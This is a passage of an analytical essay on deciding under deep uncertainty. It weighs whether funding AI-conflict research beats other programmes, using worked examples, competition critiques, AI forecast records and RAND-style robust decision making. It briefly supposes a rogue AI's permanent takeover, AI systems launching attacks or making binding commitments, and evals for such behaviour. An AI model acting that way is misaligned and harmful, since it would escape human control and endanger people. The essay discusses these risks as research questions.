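In an illustration with rough guesses, DiGiovanni supposes that research on controlling AI systems makes a permanent takeover by a rogue AI 2 percentage points less likely. One of those points goes to a future run by benevolent humans, and nearly all the rest to futures worth 0. If the rogue AI's future is worth 0.7, the research does good when the benevolent future is worth 2 but harm when it is worth only 0.2. DiGiovanni considers both figures defensible, because nobody knows what either group would do with the universe.

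DiGiovanni argues that we have some information about unknown considerations, but that it points in conflicting directions, so we can't assume they cancel out as we naturally might if we had no idea which way they pointed. Learning of a new way an intervention could backfire should change our view of what else we have missed. Our interests and social circles also affect which possibilities occur to us, so the ones we know are not a fair sample.

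DiGiovanni also claims that risk aversion and ignoring small probabilities do not solve the problem, because the difficulty is how to evaluate the outcomes, not how to weigh unlikely ones. The worked example supports this. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the break-even probability falls from 1.8% to 0.9%, but both figures lie inside the foundation's range. At a 10% probability of conflict, the conflict programme scores −7 if it halves the risk and −205 if it raises the risk by half, while the gains programme scores −101. These probabilities are also too large to ignore. Risk-averse rules therefore help a foundation only if it knows whether its programme raises or lowers the risk.

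### Acting on a best guess

Some critics reject the ranges altogether. They argue that everyone faces unawareness, since even someone deciding whether to eat a sandwich can't list every way it might go wrong. People still eat sandwiches, and forecasters put useful probabilities on political events without a complete list of what could happen. On this view, the far future is only a harder case of the same problem, so donors should make their best guess and act on it.

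DiGiovanni answers that the difference in degree matters. We know how sandwiches affect bodies and have eaten many of them, so no reasonable way of filling in the details changes the decision. When we consider an action's effect on the whole future, some reasonable ways of filling in the details reverse the decision.

The critics defend cancelling out with an example of two hidden piles of objects. If you know nothing about the piles, you should expect them to balance on average, and seeing someone take a pebble from one should change your expectation a little. DiGiovanni's side replies that we do have evidence about AI, but it conflicts. Someone torn over whether a pause in AI development would reduce risk wouldn't become convinced because an open letter supporting it grew from 34,000 signatures to 40,000. The critics think the extra signatures are a weak reason to change one's mind, with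 an effect much smaller than the shifts in their opinion as they think, while DiGiovanni thinks they are no reason at all.

The foundation need not settle this if it has a best guess that is easy to defend, but the guess, and therefore which programme wins, depends on the method. Suppose it treats every probability between 0.1% and 10% as equally likely. The average is then about 5%, and the conflict programme wins comfortably. If it instead spreads its confidence evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that a figure between 0.1% and 1% is as likely as one between 1% and 10%, the average is about 2.1%, and the conflict programme wins narrowly. If it picks 1%, the middle of the range on that scale, the gains programme wins.

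Averaging favours the conflict programme because high estimates raise the average more than low ones lower it. But a chance of backfiring removes much of that advantage. With the 2.1% average, the programme loses if the chance that it raises the risk by half instead of halving it is more than about 9%. With the 5% average, that threshold is about a third.

In August 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for critiques of the unawareness argument. Elliott Thornley won first place among 76 entries (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). The three judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, a co-author of DiGiovanni's. They said the entries had not significantly changed their minds, and did not award a prize of up to $50,000 reserved for an exceptional essay. Since DiGiovanni wrote the argument and the other judges had also worked on cluelessness, their verdict is weak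 evidence that the argument is sound, but their comments show where it can be challenged.

Thornley accepts the use of sets of probabilities but argues that they still rule out some actions. An action that is not best on any probability in the set is worse than some random choice between other actions, just as the wasteful split was worse than a coin toss. The judge who discussed the essay admired the argument but pointed out that an action can be best on one probability and terrible on others. This applies to the foundation, since each of its two programmes is best on some probability in the range.

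Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, proposes degrees of preference. One formula takes the midpoint of each option's range of expected values and divides the difference between the midpoints by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. If the conflict programme is certain to halve the risk, the formula gives it a preference of about 0.22 over the gains programme. If it might instead raise the risk by half, the gains programme leads by about 0.27. A foundation could thus treat the evidence as favouring one programme without treating it as decisive. According to the judges' comments in *Results*, a weakness is that the edges of the ranges are themselves vague. The formula depends heavily on these edges. If the highest probability is 3% instead of 10%, and the conflict programme has no chance of backfiring, the preference moves to about 0.05 in favour of the gains programme.

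*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) develops another response, which is to set aside the effects we are clueless about and decide on the rest. A donor could then choose malaria nets because they clearly help living children. Kollin and colleagues say their approach favours helping people now over trying to shape the distant future. That would count against any programme whose main benefit is preventing astronomical suffering, though reducing the chance of a war in the next few years might still be justified. One drawback is that the approach can rank options in a circle, and some versions can also choose an option that turns out worse than another whatever happens.

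*The Train to Arbitraryland* tests the premise that our beliefs are always too vague to tell us which action is better. It starts with a button that would certainly prevent an otherwise certain catastrophe. Pressing it seems clearly better than not pressing it. The essay then adds uncertainty and ways of backfiring to find where the comparison becomes arbitrary. It doesn't identify any real action that passes this test, but the method suits work on AI conflict. Discouraging an automated system from launching a nuclear attack on a false alarm is similar to pressing the button, while publishing new techniques for binding commitments is very different.

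### The record of AI forecasts

How much a foundation should trust a best guess about AI depends partly on how accurate earlier guesses were. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, the people with the best records in predicting political events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

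| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
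| When AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most about both tests. Before AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a list of famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward, Todd had put the chance of it doing so by the end of 2027 at 7%. Alexander (2026) adds in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters had put the chance for that year at 5%. Events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, so one surprise proves little. A long run of errors in the same direction is more worrying because it suggests a shared mistake, which averaging more forecasters would not remove.

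Some forecasts were too fast, including *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised this to about 75%. Near-term forecasts have also been better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But forecasters missed by 20 percentage points on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Todd also forecast more accurately after correcting two mistakes in late 2025, and correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

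None of these forecasts is about conflict. Faster progress than expected means that AI systems may gain the power to wage or threaten war sooner, leaving less time to prepare, but it doesn't show that they will use it. Still, the experts' record is a reason not to treat a narrow range of expert opinion as the full range of what could happen. If experts agreed that the probability of conflict lay between 0.1% and 1%, that range would favour the gains programme, but a foundation that had seen them misjudge progress by decades would have reason to widen it.

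The foundation also needs to forecast what its own programme would change, which is harder. Alexander reports that AI forecasters now match the best people on ordinary questions, but were significantly worse at *conditional* questions in a test about a year earlier. An example is how likely a market crash is if a certain party wins an election. Even a good conditional forecast can mislead about cause and effect, because a bad economy might cause both the election result and the crash. Similarly, if conflict research gets more money when war looks likely, the years with the most research could be the most dangerous even if the research helps.

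The Forecasting Research Institute has found a way to study causal forecasts using a strategy game like *Civilization*. Researchers can repeatedly return to a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. Similar experiments could test the conflict programme on a small scale. Researchers could replay a simulated crisis with and without a tool that lets AI players verify each other's promises, and count how often each version ends in war. The experiments with language models showed that simulated rates of war are poor estimates of real ones, but the direction of the difference would be some evidence about whether the tool backfires.

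### Looking for options that hold up

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, developed robust decision making for problems such as planning water supplies in a changing climate. Analysts first run each option through a model under many combinations of assumptions, rather than a single best guess. They look for the conditions in which the option fails badly, redesign it to cope with them, and test it again. Only then do they ask how likely the remaining failures are.

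The foundation could evaluate its programmes in four scenarios, in which conflict is either unlikely or fairly likely and the conflict programme either halves the risk or raises it by half. The conflict programme does badly when conflict is likely and the programme backfires, so the foundation might design a cautious version that spends half its money on tests and the rest on whatever passes them. Suppose this version removes a quarter of the risk where the full programme would have halved it, and stops without effect where the full programme would have backfired.

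| Scenario | Conflict programme | Gains programme | Cautious conflict programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict 0.1% likely, work succeeds | 99.5 | 108.9 | 99.2 |
| Conflict 0.1% likely, work would backfire | 98.4 | 108.9 | 98.9 |
| Conflict 10% likely, work succeeds | 45 | −1 | 17.5 |
| Conflict 10% likely, work would backfire | −65 | −1 | −10 |
| Largest shortfall from the best option | 64 | 46 | 27.5 |

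The cautious programme is never the best choice, but it never falls short of the best by more than 27.5, in large part because it is smaller. If the tests caught nothing and it raised the risk by a quarter, its largest shortfall would be 36.5, still below that of the gains programme. The worst-probability rule ranks the gains programme higher, because its expected value is −1 at worst and the cautious programme's is −10. Where the work succeeds, the cautious programme beats the gains programme only if the probability of conflict is above about 3.5%, and evidence might show whether it is.

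Robust decision making can't include scenarios that nobody has imagined, so it doesn't answer DiGiovanni's objection, but it does favour options that are useful for many reasons. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* asks which "no regret" investments would benefit societies today whether or not a new AI risk appears. RAND also argues that resilience to AI risks hedges against several uncertainties, since countries or firms that lose the race to advanced AI could still come out ahead if they manage its risks better. Reliable communication between rival militaries would be such an investment, because it could prevent wars unrelated to AI as well as AI conflict.

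In its research on "strategic readiness", the Center on Long-Term Risk analyses how interventions could backfire, looks for the conditions in which its two main lines of work would be safe to carry out, and plans to watch for real-world developments that would signal when to proceed. Most of this research is unpublished, so outsiders can't yet judge how well it distinguishes safe interventions from dangerous ones.

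The same concern guides the choice of projects. DiGiovanni calls safe Pareto improvements an unusually robust way to prevent catastrophic conflict, because they can make conflict less harmful without shifting bargaining power or requiring the parties to agree on what is fair. Neither side gains a new advantage to exploit, which removes one common source of backfire. But AI systems or their overseers might still make commitments that rule out such agreements, and a badly designed proposal could weaken the other side's reasons to accept one.

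At a workshop in February 2026, outside experts urged the Center on Long-Term Risk to clarify its concepts further and to test models for clearly bad behaviour. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, has since begun to describe what such tests should look for. Testing a model for such behaviour is less risky than teaching it a new way to bargain, though a company that finds it still has to decide how to remove it. If AI keeps advancing faster than forecasters expect, evidence that it is safe to intervene may arrive after AI systems have made the commitments that matter.
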